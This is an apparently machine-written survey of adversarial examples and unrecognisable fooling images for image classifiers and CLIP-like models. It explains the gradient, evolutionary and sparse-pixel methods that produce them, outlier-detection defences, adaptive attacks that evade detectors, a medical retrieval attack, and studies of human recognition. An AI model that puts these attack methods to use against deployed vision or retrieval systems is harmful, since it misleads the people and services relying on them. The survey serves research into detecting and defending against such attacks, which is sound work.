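# Detecting adversarial examples and unrecognisable fooling images as out-of-distribution inputs

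## Two kinds of misleading image and the idea of rejecting outliers

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Two kinds of picture make it fail in ways that no person would. It may label a photograph of a lion "library" after a change too small to see. It may also label a picture of television static "lion" with near certainty. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) compares the two failures, and researchers have treated them as related ever since.

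The altered lion is an adversarial example, a natural image changed by a small perturbation so that a classifier mislabels it but a person still sees the original content. The static is a fooling image, which a classifier labels with high confidence although people see no object of the predicted class in it. (Some papers call fooling images "rubbish" or "distal adversarial" examples.) Neither is the kind of image the network learned from, so adding a test to the classifier that rejects unusual inputs might stop both. But they are unusual in nearly opposite ways, since the altered lion is almost identical to a real photograph, pixel for pixel, while the static resembles no photograph.

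### From pixels to confidence

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers. CaffeNet, a widely used network of the mid-2010s, takes in 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, or 154,587 numbers. A chain of layers transforms this list. Each layer multiplies its input by weights learned in training and then applies a simple non-linear function, such as setting negative values to zero. The numbers that leave an inner layer are the image's features at that layer, and the space of all their possible values is a feature space. Near the end of CaffeNet there are 4,096 features. The last layer turns them into one score for each class. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

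pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i. The largest of the resulting probabilities is the classifier's confidence.

If a classifier has three classes with logits (4, 1, 0), their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the top class gets 54.6 out of 58.3, or about 94%. Doubling the logits to (8, 2, 0) raises this to about 99.7%. Subtracting ten from each of the original logits gives (−6, −9, −10), and the top class still gets 94%, although every class now has a strongly negative score. Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, so it measures how far one class is ahead of the others, not how familiar the image is.

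Nguyen and colleagues use this difference to explain fooling images. A classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x, and in doing so divides the whole space of possible images among its classes. The region it assigns to "lion" may be vastly larger than the part that photographs of lions occupy, and an image deep inside that region gets high confidence however strange it is. An estimate of p(x), the probability of the image itself, could expose such an image, but an ordinary classifier doesn't produce one.

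### How to make an adversarial example

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013. They took a photograph, chose a wrong label for it, and used an optimiser to find the smallest perturbation that made the network give that label. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the altered pictures looked the same as the originals. They often also misled networks that had a different design or were trained on a different part of the data. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, credit Biggio and colleagues with a similar demonstration at about the same time.

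Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. Training a network already involves a cost J, which is large when the network gives a wrong label, and the gradient of that cost, which shows how it responds to a small change in each weight. The attacker computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. Then the attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the cost:

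x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

No value changes by more than ε, but the effect on the output can be large because there are so many values. In a weighted sum with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, each input contributes only 0.00007 on average, but together they contribute 10.5, far more than the top class's lead of 3 in the example above. Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect, since its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel.

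The method worked well on the networks of 2014. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read such digits easily, but one network mislabelled 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, a change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image file was enough to cause an error.

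Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. This explanation has held up less well than their method. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means they divide the space of inputs into regions and act as a linear function inside each. If the explanation were right, a photograph and its adversarial version should fall in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found them in different regions, with markedly more non-linearity along the attack's direction than along a random one. Researchers are still developing the theory. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, keeps the original definition of an adversarial example as a natural-looking input very close to a real one.

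### Outliers, scores and thresholds

Statisticians treat the training images as a sample from a probability distribution, the training distribution. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input does not come from this distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their labels remain valid (cartoons instead of photographs), from semantic shift, in which the inputs have no valid label (an airplane given to a classifier of cats and dogs). They also distinguish OOD inputs from outliers in the older statistical sense, which are points that differ strongly from the rest, because an outlier may be a rare draw from the training distribution.

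By these definitions, static is clearly an OOD input. The altered lion is a less clear case, because it still has a correct label and is very close to an image that did come from the distribution. Someone manufactured it, so strictly speaking it did not come from the distribution itself, but a detector has only the pixels to work with, not the image's history.

A common argument that it is nevertheless abnormal appeals to the data manifold, the thin, lower-dimensional region of pixel space where natural images are assumed to lie. Filling in 154,587 values at random almost always gives static, so photographs must occupy a tiny part of the space. The manifold is like a sheet of paper hanging in a room, where you can move a long way along the sheet but a very short step at right angles leaves it. Goodfellow and colleagues judged that their networks "only behave reasonably on a very thin manifold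 encompassing the training data". Nobody has an exact description of this manifold for photographs, so every claim about distance from it relies on an approximation.

A detector computes an outlier score for each input and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of outliers it rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of normal images it rejects. Suppose five normal images score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and five outliers score 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10.

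| Reject scores above | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 100% | 40% |
| 5.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 8.5 | 40% | 0% |

No single threshold is the right one, so researchers usually report a figure that covers all of them. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the AUROC is the area under that curve. The AUROC equals the chance that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random normal image. In the example, the outlier has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some papers treat the normal images as the positives, but Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that the AUROC is the same either way.

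A detector can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly. If one input in a thousand is an outlier, the middle row of the table corresponds to about 250 false alarms for each outlier stopped. AUROC is also an average over the outliers the experimenter chose, whereas an attacker needs only one image that gets past the detector.

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the simplest score available, the classifier's own confidence, and rejected inputs for which it was low. Their results show that confidence can be useful for ranking inputs even when its value is misleading. An MNIST classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, yet the detector reached an AUROC of 90% on the same noise because most real digits received even higher confidence. The method depends on this gap, which disappears for the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved until the confidence reached 99.99%.

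### Three ways of being far from the data

Another family of detectors measures how far an input lies from the training data. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) count the choice of distance measure among the field's basic difficulties. They trace this difficulty to the vagueness of a 1969 definition, which describes an outlier as a sample that deviates "markedly" from the others. Three distance measures recur in work on misleading images.

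The most direct measure is distance in pixel space, usually from the nearest training image or, for an adversarial example, from the photograph it started as. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The L∞ norm (also called the max norm) is the largest change to any single value. The two can differ widely. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a CaffeNet input by 1/255, which nobody would notice, gives an L2 distance of about 1.5 and an L∞ distance of 0.004. Turning one black pixel white instead gives a similar L2 distance, 1.7, but an L∞ distance of 1, the largest possible.

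Distance to the data manifold is meant to capture how unnatural an image is, which pixel distance does not measure. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel may produce an image that is far from the original in L2 distance but just as natural. A perturbation with a much smaller L2 norm may move the photograph off the manifold if it points in a direction in which photographs never vary.

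The third measure compares features instead of pixels. A popular version is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a deviation relative to the typical spread in that direction. If training images typically vary by 1 along one feature and by 10 along another, a deviation of 5 is unusual along the first but not the second.

Feature distance looks promising for detecting adversarial examples because the label can change only if the network processes the altered image differently somewhere. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared the features of adversarial ImageNet images with those of real ones. In most cases, the features had moved away from the class the image still appeared to belong to and towards the attacker's target class. So an image can be close to the data in pixels but some way from its own class in features. But those features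 may not be abnormal, since they could resemble those of real images in the target class.

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that an attacker can make a network represent one image almost as it would an unrelated one. They took a source photograph and an unrelated guide photograph, and adjusted the source until its features at a chosen layer were as close as possible to the guide's, without changing any pixel value by more than 10 steps out of 255. In a test on 100 random pairs with CaffeNet, the network never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's. The altered image was often the guide's nearest neighbour in feature space. Sabour and colleagues then fitted a local statistical model to the features of the guide's neighbours and found that the altered images fitted it about as well as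 natural ones did, so such features "are not outliers per se". Adversarial examples made only to change the label fitted poorly, so a feature-based detector has a real chance of catching those. The method often failed on handwritten digits and low-resolution images unless the perturbation became visible.

Fooling images can show the reverse disagreement, lying far from any photograph in pixels but almost matching one in a network's late features. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, began with white noise and adjusted it until its activations at one stage of a network matched those of a natural image. All later stages then match too, so the network gives both images the same label. When the match was at a late stage, many of the resulting images still looked like noise, and people asked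 to sort them into 16 categories did little better than chance.

### Attackers who know about the detector

It matters whether the attacker aimed to fool the detector as well as the classifier. A fixed attack, such as the plain fast gradient sign method, targets only the classifier. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the detector to find an image that both misleads the classifier and passes the detector. In practice, the attacker adds a term for the detector to the optimiser's objective so that the search avoids images with high outlier scores.

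Carlini and Wagner grade attackers by what they know about the detector. A zero-knowledge adversary is unaware that a detector exists and produces fixed attacks. A perfect-knowledge adversary has the detector's parameters and can optimise against it directly. A limited-knowledge adversary knows the type of detector and how its owner trained it, but has no access to the trained detector. This attacker trains a substitute and attacks that instead, because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. A detector that stops only fixed attacks may depend on features of those attacks that an informed attacker will quickly remove.

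### One test for both?

In 2018 most researchers evaluated detectors on OOD inputs or on adversarial examples, seldom on both. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) knew of no detector that worked well on both, and proposed one in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They argued that both kinds of input are abnormal, far from the training distribution "statistically or adversarially", and that this distance should show in a network's features even when its confidence doesn't reveal it. A single score based on the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class would then detect both.

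Li and colleagues think that detectors of this type address the wrong question even when there is no attacker. A network learns features that distinguish its training classes from one another, but it isn't trained to learn features that would distinguish those classes from anything else. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The problem is more serious for images designed to mislead, because an attacker can search for this overlap.

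Whether one outlier test can catch both kinds of image therefore depends on which distance it measures, how well it does so, and whether an attacker can shrink that distance while the network still gives the wrong label. Researchers are still proposing new detectors, including recent ones that use networks trained on both images and text, as in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

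## Experiments that produced confident images with no recognisable content

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to produce recognisable pictures, not static that a network would label "lion". On a website called PicBreeder, visitors had bred pictures out of simple mathematical patterns by choosing the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. An ImageNet network often gave the results labels related to the breeders' own names for them. Nguyen and colleagues used the network's confidence, instead of visitors' choices, to select which pictures survived. The confidence rose, but most of the pictures were unrecognisable, at least to the experimenters. Later studies asked other people whether they could recognise anything in such pictures.

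The search targeted two networks. LeNet classifies MNIST digits with an error rate of 0.94%. AlexNet, a close relative of CaffeNet, sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its top prediction is wrong 42.6% of the time.

### Evolution by pixels and by patterns

An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a population of candidates and keeps the changes that help. Nguyen and colleagues used a version called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best image found so far for each class, meaning the one the network classifies with the highest confidence. At each step it picks one of these images at random, mutates it and runs the result through the network. If the new image gets higher confidence for any class than that class's current best, it replaces it. An image kept as a mediocre lizard can therefore be an ancestor of the best motorcycle image. The algorithm needs only the network's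 outputs, not its weights.

The changes a mutation can make depend on how the algorithm stores an image. The direct encoding stores every pixel value, 784 for MNIST and 196,608 for ImageNet. These values start as random noise. Each has a 10% chance of changing at first, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. Because the values change independently, the images still look like static as they evolve.

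The indirect encoding stores each image as a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small function that takes a pixel's coordinates (x, y) and returns its colour. Each node in the network applies a sine, a Gaussian, a sigmoid or a linear function. A Gaussian of x makes the picture symmetrical, because it has the same value at equal distances left and right of the centre, and a sine of y produces bands that repeat from top to bottom. Evolution changes the weights, the connections and the choice of functions, and a single mutation can change the whole picture. The networks start with no inner nodes and gain them over time, so simple patterns come first.

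On MNIST, the pixel search took fewer than 50 generations to find unrecognisable images that LeNet assigned to each digit with 99.99% confidence. By 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99% with either encoding. The patterns contained hints of their digits. Images labelled "1" tended to have vertical bars, and those labelled "2" often had a horizontal bar in the lower half.

Confident images were harder to produce for ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, the pixel search had reached a median confidence of only 21.59%, although it found images for 45 classes with confidence of 99% or more. The pattern search reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real validation photographs was 60.3%, and 86.7% on those it labelled correctly. A confidence threshold high enough to reject half of the pattern images would therefore also reject more than half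 of the correctly labelled photographs.

Much of the gap between 21.59% for static and 88.11% for patterns comes from how long the searches ran. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both searches on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 (a deeper network of the same general type) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches). They began with the original budgets, about 8,000 trial images per class for static and 2,000 for patterns, and then allowed 50,000 per class for both. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes.

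| Network | Pixels, original budget | Pixels, 50,000 trials | Patterns, original budget | Patterns, 50,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.9% | 99.9% | 90.8% | 99.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 79.5% | 51.6% | 81.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 99.5% | 79.5% | 92.4% |

Given enough trials, plain static fools AlexNet as effectively as patterns do. Static most easily fools ViT-B/16, the newest of the three designs. Better accuracy on photographs evidently doesn't make a model less likely to classify static with confidence.

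The original pattern search had difficulty producing confident images for the many breeds of dog and cat. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The network was trained on more images of dogs and cats than of other things, so it may have overfitted them less. Alternatively, the softmax function may be responsible, because an image that raises the logit for one spaniel breed is likely to raise the logits for other spaniels too, and confidence depends on the gap between logits. If the second explanation is right, the network is no better at rejecting these images and only divides its confidence among several breeds.

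Once you know the label, you can often see which features of the object the search found. The "starfish" image is orange and watery blue, the "baseball" is white with red stitches, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons. Many of the images repeat one such feature. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, confidence usually fell a little, so the extra copies had raised it even when a real object would have fewer. They concluded that the network had learned small and medium-sized features of objects more than their overall structure.

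### Gradient ascent, and images that fool several networks

With access to a network's weights, fooling images can be made using gradients instead of evolution. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average of all ImageNet images plus a little noise, computed the gradient of one class's softmax output with respect to the pixels, moved the pixels a small step along it, and repeated this until the confidence reached 99.99%. The fast gradient sign method uses the same kind of gradient to make adversarial examples, but it has to keep the image close to a photograph, while this procedure sets no limit on how much the image can change. The results were mostly unrecognisable. When Nguyen and colleagues also moved the pixel values slightly back towards the average at every step, parts of real objects became easier to see and the mean confidence dropped to about 98.6%.

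An image that exploits quirks of one network should fail on another. "Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" (Nguyen et al., 2015) tested this by evolving pattern images on one network and giving them to another that differed only in its random starting weights. On ImageNet, the second network chose the same label for 64.4% of the images, where chance agreement would be about 0.1%. Both networks gave that label at least 99% confidence for only 6.1%. On MNIST, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. Agreement was lower between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet to 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. So the images exploit both features that networks share and quirks of individual networks.

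Averaging the confidence of several networks as a defence makes them only somewhat harder to fool than AlexNet alone. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against the mean output of CaffeNet, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. After 4,000 generations, they had images with a mean confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median confidence over all classes was 65.2%.

### More space than the data fill

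Nguyen and colleagues trace these results to the large regions that a classifier assigns to each class. Such a classifier is a discriminative model, which means that it learns only p(y|x). Consider one that tells cats from dogs by weight alone, and suppose that for an animal of w kilograms it computes

p(dog|w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w − 10)/2))

A hypothetical classifier that identifies dogs by weight alone gives a 20 kg dog a 99.3% probability of being a dog, and a 5,000 kg elephant a probability of almost exactly 100%. Nothing in the training data was heavier than a large dog, but the classifier has to assign every weight to one class or the other, and the elephant is further into the dog side of the boundary than any dog. An image has 150,000 or more values instead of one, so there are far more possible inputs unlike anything in the training data.

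A generative model learns the joint probability p(y, x), which equals p(y|x) · p(x). For the elephant image, p(x) would be practically zero, so the system could discount its 100% confidence. In 2014 no generative model worked well on data of ImageNet's size, so Nguyen and colleagues only proposed this approach, and it was tested later. One discouraging result already existed. Goodfellow and colleagues had used adversarial perturbations to raise a generative network's error on MNIST digits from 0.88% to 97.5%. Those perturbed images were close to real digits, so the result does not establish how such a model would respond to static.

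Goodfellow and colleagues called the evolutionary search for fooling images "overkill". They argued that these images, which they call "rubbish class" examples, result from the same linear behaviour as adversarial examples. A linear function's output keeps growing with distance from the data, so almost any distant point can produce a confident prediction. They fed 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to MNIST classifiers and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, made an error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Replacing its softmax layer with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit lowered the error rate to 68%. A model with no hidden layers still made errors on 59.8%, so depth is not the cause.

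This noise may make the argument look stronger than it is. It has a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, and if pixels were scaled from 0 to 1, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' other MNIST experiments, about two thirds of the values fall outside the range an image file can hold. The labels were also very uneven, with 45.3% of the maxout network's errors being "5" and none being "8". Producing a chosen label is harder, so they added a single gradient step towards that class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one attempt succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They acknowledged that an evolutionary or similar search might still be necessary on ImageNet, where a step towards one class can easily raise the score of another.

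A radial basis function (RBF) network made no errors on the noise. It gives a class high probability only near a learned centre μ, in the simplest case p = exp(−β‖x − μ‖²), so its confidence falls with distance from μ instead of growing. This also makes it generalise poorly. Even on clean digits, its average confidence was only 60.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper networks with enough of this behaviour to resist adversarial perturbation, but these failed to fit their training data.

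### A blank image and a few pixels

When a fooling image labelled "baseball" contains stitching, the network may be responding to a real characteristic of baseballs, and its mistake may be only one of degree. In *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) aimed to rule out that possibility with sparse fooling images, which are a single flat colour except for a few pixels.

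The search for these pixels used differential evolution. Each candidate is a list of positions and colours for, for example, five pixels. The algorithm makes a new candidate by adding half the difference between two lists to a third, and keeps it if confidence in the target class rises. With 500 candidates and 3,000 rounds, five pixels on a black CIFAR-10 image (about 0.5% of its pixels) gave VGG16, a standard convolutional network, an average confidence of 99% in each of the ten classes when it was the target. The plain black image had scored 0% for "plane".

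The base colour mattered a good deal. Kumano and colleagues found no image with a blue background that VGG16 labelled "car", even after altering 125 pixels, but they suspect that their search was too weak. A gradient method later did produce blue "cars". Other cases needed no search, such as a plain green square that a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 labelled "plane" with 99% confidence.

For a linear classifier with two classes Kumano and colleagues can say exactly when such an image exists. A confidence of M requires a logit gap of ln(M/(1 − M)), which is 2.2 for 90% and 9.2 for 99.99%. On a black background, turning pixel i fully on adds R·δᵢ to the gap, where R is the largest pixel value and δᵢ is the difference between the two classes' weights for that pixel. It is therefore enough that

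R · (sum of the k largest δᵢ) ≥ ln(M/(1 − M))

The left side grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels k as long as k is small, while the right side grows only with the logarithm of the odds, so a few more pixels increase confidence a great deal.

Their method mostly failed on ImageNet, where five pixels are only 0.01% of the image, though a much longer search found one grey image with ten altered pixels that ResNet-50 labelled "centipede" with 91% confidence. Gupta and colleagues had much more success with a cruder method, also called SPOOF. It starts from a black image, randomly changes one colour value of a random pixel, and keeps the change if confidence in the target class rises. After 50,000 trials, the median confidence was 96.9% on AlexNet, 98.0% on ResNet-50 and 99.6% on ViT-B/16, with between 1.3% and 3.6% of the pixels altered. The means for AlexNet and ResNet-50 were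 much lower, at 75.4% and 79.5%, so a minority of classes stayed at low confidence on those models, but hardly any did on ViT-B/16.

For outlier detection, the network's internal activations matter more than its confidence. Kumano and colleagues projected VGG16's activations at the second-to-last layer onto two dimensions and found that sparse fooling images for each class, such as "plane", landed among the real images of that class. They inferred that detectors which look for unusual late-layer features could not separate fooling images from real ones. That goes further than their evidence, because they did not run those detectors, and images that overlap in two dimensions may be far apart in the hundreds that the projection discards. However, they could also choose a real photograph and find a nearly black image with similar late-layer features, so the overlap is not just an artefact of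 the projection.

They blame part of the problem on max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood and so discards the feature's exact position. Of four small networks trained on digits and clothing, the one with max pooling was the easiest to fool. A capsule network, built to preserve spatial relations, never gave a sparse image more than 22% confidence, but it gave real digits only 20%, so this is weak evidence that it resists fooling.

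### Teaching the network a class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make a network harder to fool by retraining it with an extra class for images that had fooled it. They then evolved new images to fool the retrained network and repeated the process. With MNIST they did this for fifteen networks, by which point fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence for the new images fell to 73% with the fourth network and 76% with the seventh but rose again each time, and it was 99.15% with the fifteenth.

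On ImageNet, a single round made a large difference. Nguyen and colleagues put 9,000 pattern images in a 1,001st class, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has, and trained a new network on the enlarged set. The pattern search then reached a median confidence of 11.7% instead of 88.1%, while the error rate on real photographs stayed at 42.6%. They suspect that CPPN pictures are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. They also gave the new network 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures, which were made with the same generator, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had therefore learned to detect the generator's style rather than the absence of an object.

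Similar retraining gave Gupta and colleagues much less protection. On AlexNet the pattern search still reached 84%, down from 91%. The pixel search fell from 79.5% to 2.6% on ResNet-50 but was unaffected on the other two networks, and SPOOF reached at least 97% on all three when allowed 150,000 trials. However, they retrained only the last layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained every layer. The last layer can use only the features that the frozen layers supply, so if those features are nearly the same for a fooling image and a photograph, adding a class does little to separate them.

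Kumano and colleagues retrained all of VGG16 four times on black-based sparse images. Each new network recognised every held-out sparse image of the kinds it had trained on. Fresh attacks on the four networks succeeded in 62%, 89%, 35% and 19% of cases, in that order. But when they changed the background from black to white, 99% of attacks on the last network succeeded. Goodfellow and colleagues had found the same problem with Gaussian noise. They trained a network to make no errors on it, but the network failed again on inputs one gradient step away from the noise.

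### Images that outrank real photographs

Many current systems, such as CLIP, do not choose from a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of an image and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The match score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A search engine built on CLIP ranks its images by this score, so a fooling image must score higher than real photographs of the thing described, whereas a fooling image for an ordinary classifier only has to make one class score higher than the others.

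Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, made single images that do this for many captions at once. Their objective is the score of the worst-matching caption, so the search cannot settle for an excellent match with a few. They optimised it in three ways:

- gradient descent on the pixels, starting from a random image, which gives an unrecognisable result
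- an evolutionary search over the inputs of an image decoder (taken from the image generator Stable Diffusion), which requires only CLIP's scores
- gradient steps from an existing picture, with no pixel value allowed to move more than 15 steps out of 255

The third kind still shows its original subject under visible artefacts, so it is closer to an adversarial example than to a fooling image.

Ten famous paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles as captions, while the image from plain gradient descent scored 0.54 or 0.55 for all ten titles. For 25 ImageNet classes, one such image outscored 99.92% of the validation photographs of those classes, and the evolved image outscored 97.92%. The gradient image also outscored an average of 87.3% of the photographs across the other 975 classes, whose captions had not been targeted.

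Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to the modality gap, meaning that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions. This is why even a painting and its title score only about 0.3. An unnatural image might get closer to the captions than natural images can. As evidence, they moved the two sets of embeddings closer together, by an amount that preserved most of CLIP's accuracy. The gradient image then outscored only 3.2% of the photographs, but a new image made against the adjusted model outscored 63.2%. They also trained a separate network to detect the third method's artefacts, and it was right 99.01% of the time on images from that method. They did not test it against an attacker trying to evade it.

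A newer experiment suggests that the gap is only part of the explanation. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) adapted the random pixel search to embeddings. They started from a white image, tried 50,000 edits per target, and kept those that raised the image's similarity to the target. With CLIP, the resulting images had an average similarity of 0.331 to their ImageNet captions, compared with 0.267 for real photographs, though the search had changed only 0.29% of the colour values. CLIP ranked the intended caption first out of 1,000 in 94.1% of cases. The same number of edits at random places had almost no effect.

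They then tested DINOv3, which was trained on images alone and so has no modality gap between image and text embeddings. Each target was the average embedding of a class's photographs, and it still ranked first for 85.8% of the nearly blank images. These images had a higher median similarity than real photographs (0.637 against 0.610), but a lower mean. Fooling images evidently don't depend on a modality gap, although one may make CLIP easier to fool.

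Gupta and colleagues also gradually blended each nearly blank image into a real photograph of the target. The similarity score often fell sharply before recovering, and they conclude that the fooling images lie in regions disconnected from natural images. The drop shows that the nearly blank image is not just a faint version of the photograph. But a straight blend is only one path between the two images, and the score might stay high along another.

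In a medical test, the fooling images had no visible anatomy but matched radiology reports better than the patients' own X-rays did. Their average score was 0.51, against 0.41 for the X-rays, under BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medicine. When such an image ranked first in a search and was passed to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures, Qwen could not complete its task. The attack withheld the evidence Qwen needed but did not make it mistake the image for a chest X-ray.

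*FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a different case because it raises CLIP's score while keeping the picture good-looking and its content recognisable. The researchers start from a picture of sunflowers and maximise its average score over a set of captions, penalising uneven scores and pixel values outside a set range. The resulting image scores nearly 0.66 on average for the ten painting titles and, in their judgement, is about as clear as the original. People still see sunflowers, not the content in the captions.

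Chen and colleagues noticed that these images depend heavily on colour. Converting them to greyscale lowered their scores by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for unaltered images. Their detector converts each image to greyscale and flags it if its score falls by more than both a set amount and a set proportion. It was 91% accurate on altered and original photographs from 25 ImageNet classes. They caution that other attacks produce different score distributions, so the thresholds may not work for them. They also argue that an informed attacker would face conflicting demands, but they did not run such an attack. One obvious attack would be to search only among grey images, whose scores cannot fall because converting them to greyscale doesn't change them.

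For models that answer in words, the evidence concerns related failures rather than images optimised to have no content. *Mirage Probes* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that such models give confident and often correct answers to questions about an image when no image is provided. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) describes tests in which models stated their confidence as a photograph was degraded. Claude correctly placed a bridge in Kyoto with 90% confidence, but under heavy blur it placed the scene at Lake Como with 75% confidence. GPT-4V, given a photograph buried in random noise, described noise and declined to answer. These are single examples from older models, but a classifier could label the input as noise only if someone had added a class for it.

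## Whether people recognise anything in fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues noticed that a few of their evolved, supposedly unrecognisable images clearly resemble their class once you know its name. These include the images for a computer keyboard, a bagel, a strawberry and a monarch butterfly. The researchers thought nobody would name these classes unprompted. Psychologists later tested people on the images and disagreed about the results, partly because naming an object unprompted is much harder than picking its name from a list.

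### Guessing the network's label

For *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. In most of these, they told people about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer. The first experiment used 48 of the evolved pattern images. Each image had two labels under it, the one AlexNet had given it and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 images. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

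A random alternative can make the choice too easy. For example, an orange-yellow blob fits "bagel" better than "pinwheel" on colour alone. The second experiment offered AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", and people still tended to pick its first choice. In the third, people chose from all 48 labels. Another group was given the same labels but simply asked "What is this?", and the results were nearly the same, so the instruction to think like a machine made little difference.

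Zhou and Firestone's fourth experiment used eight evolved images of static. People saw a class name with five photographs of that class, and chose the static image that fitted best. They did better than chance on all eight images and improved with practice. The last three experiments used altered pictures of real things: handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with an adversarial texture. The changes were often easy to see. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could guess the network's label for a photograph like the altered panda, in which the change is too small to notice.

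### How much people agree with the network

After the first experiment, Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people scored above chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that this is a poor guide to how often people agree with the network. Someone guessing among 48 labels for 48 images will get one match on average, so a person with two matches scores above chance even if they disagree with the network about the other 46 images. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. If everyone guessed at random, about 26% would get two or more matches and 37% exactly one, so about 45% would count as agreeing with the network.

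Dujmović and colleagues used the same data to calculate mean agreement, the average share of images for which people chose the network's label. The table compares the two measures.

| Images and choice | People above chance | Images above chance | Mean agreement | Agreement from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
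| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight images to choose from | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine other digits | 89% | 73% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noise patch, two labels | 87% | 100% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects, two labels | 83% | 78% | 59.6% | 50% |

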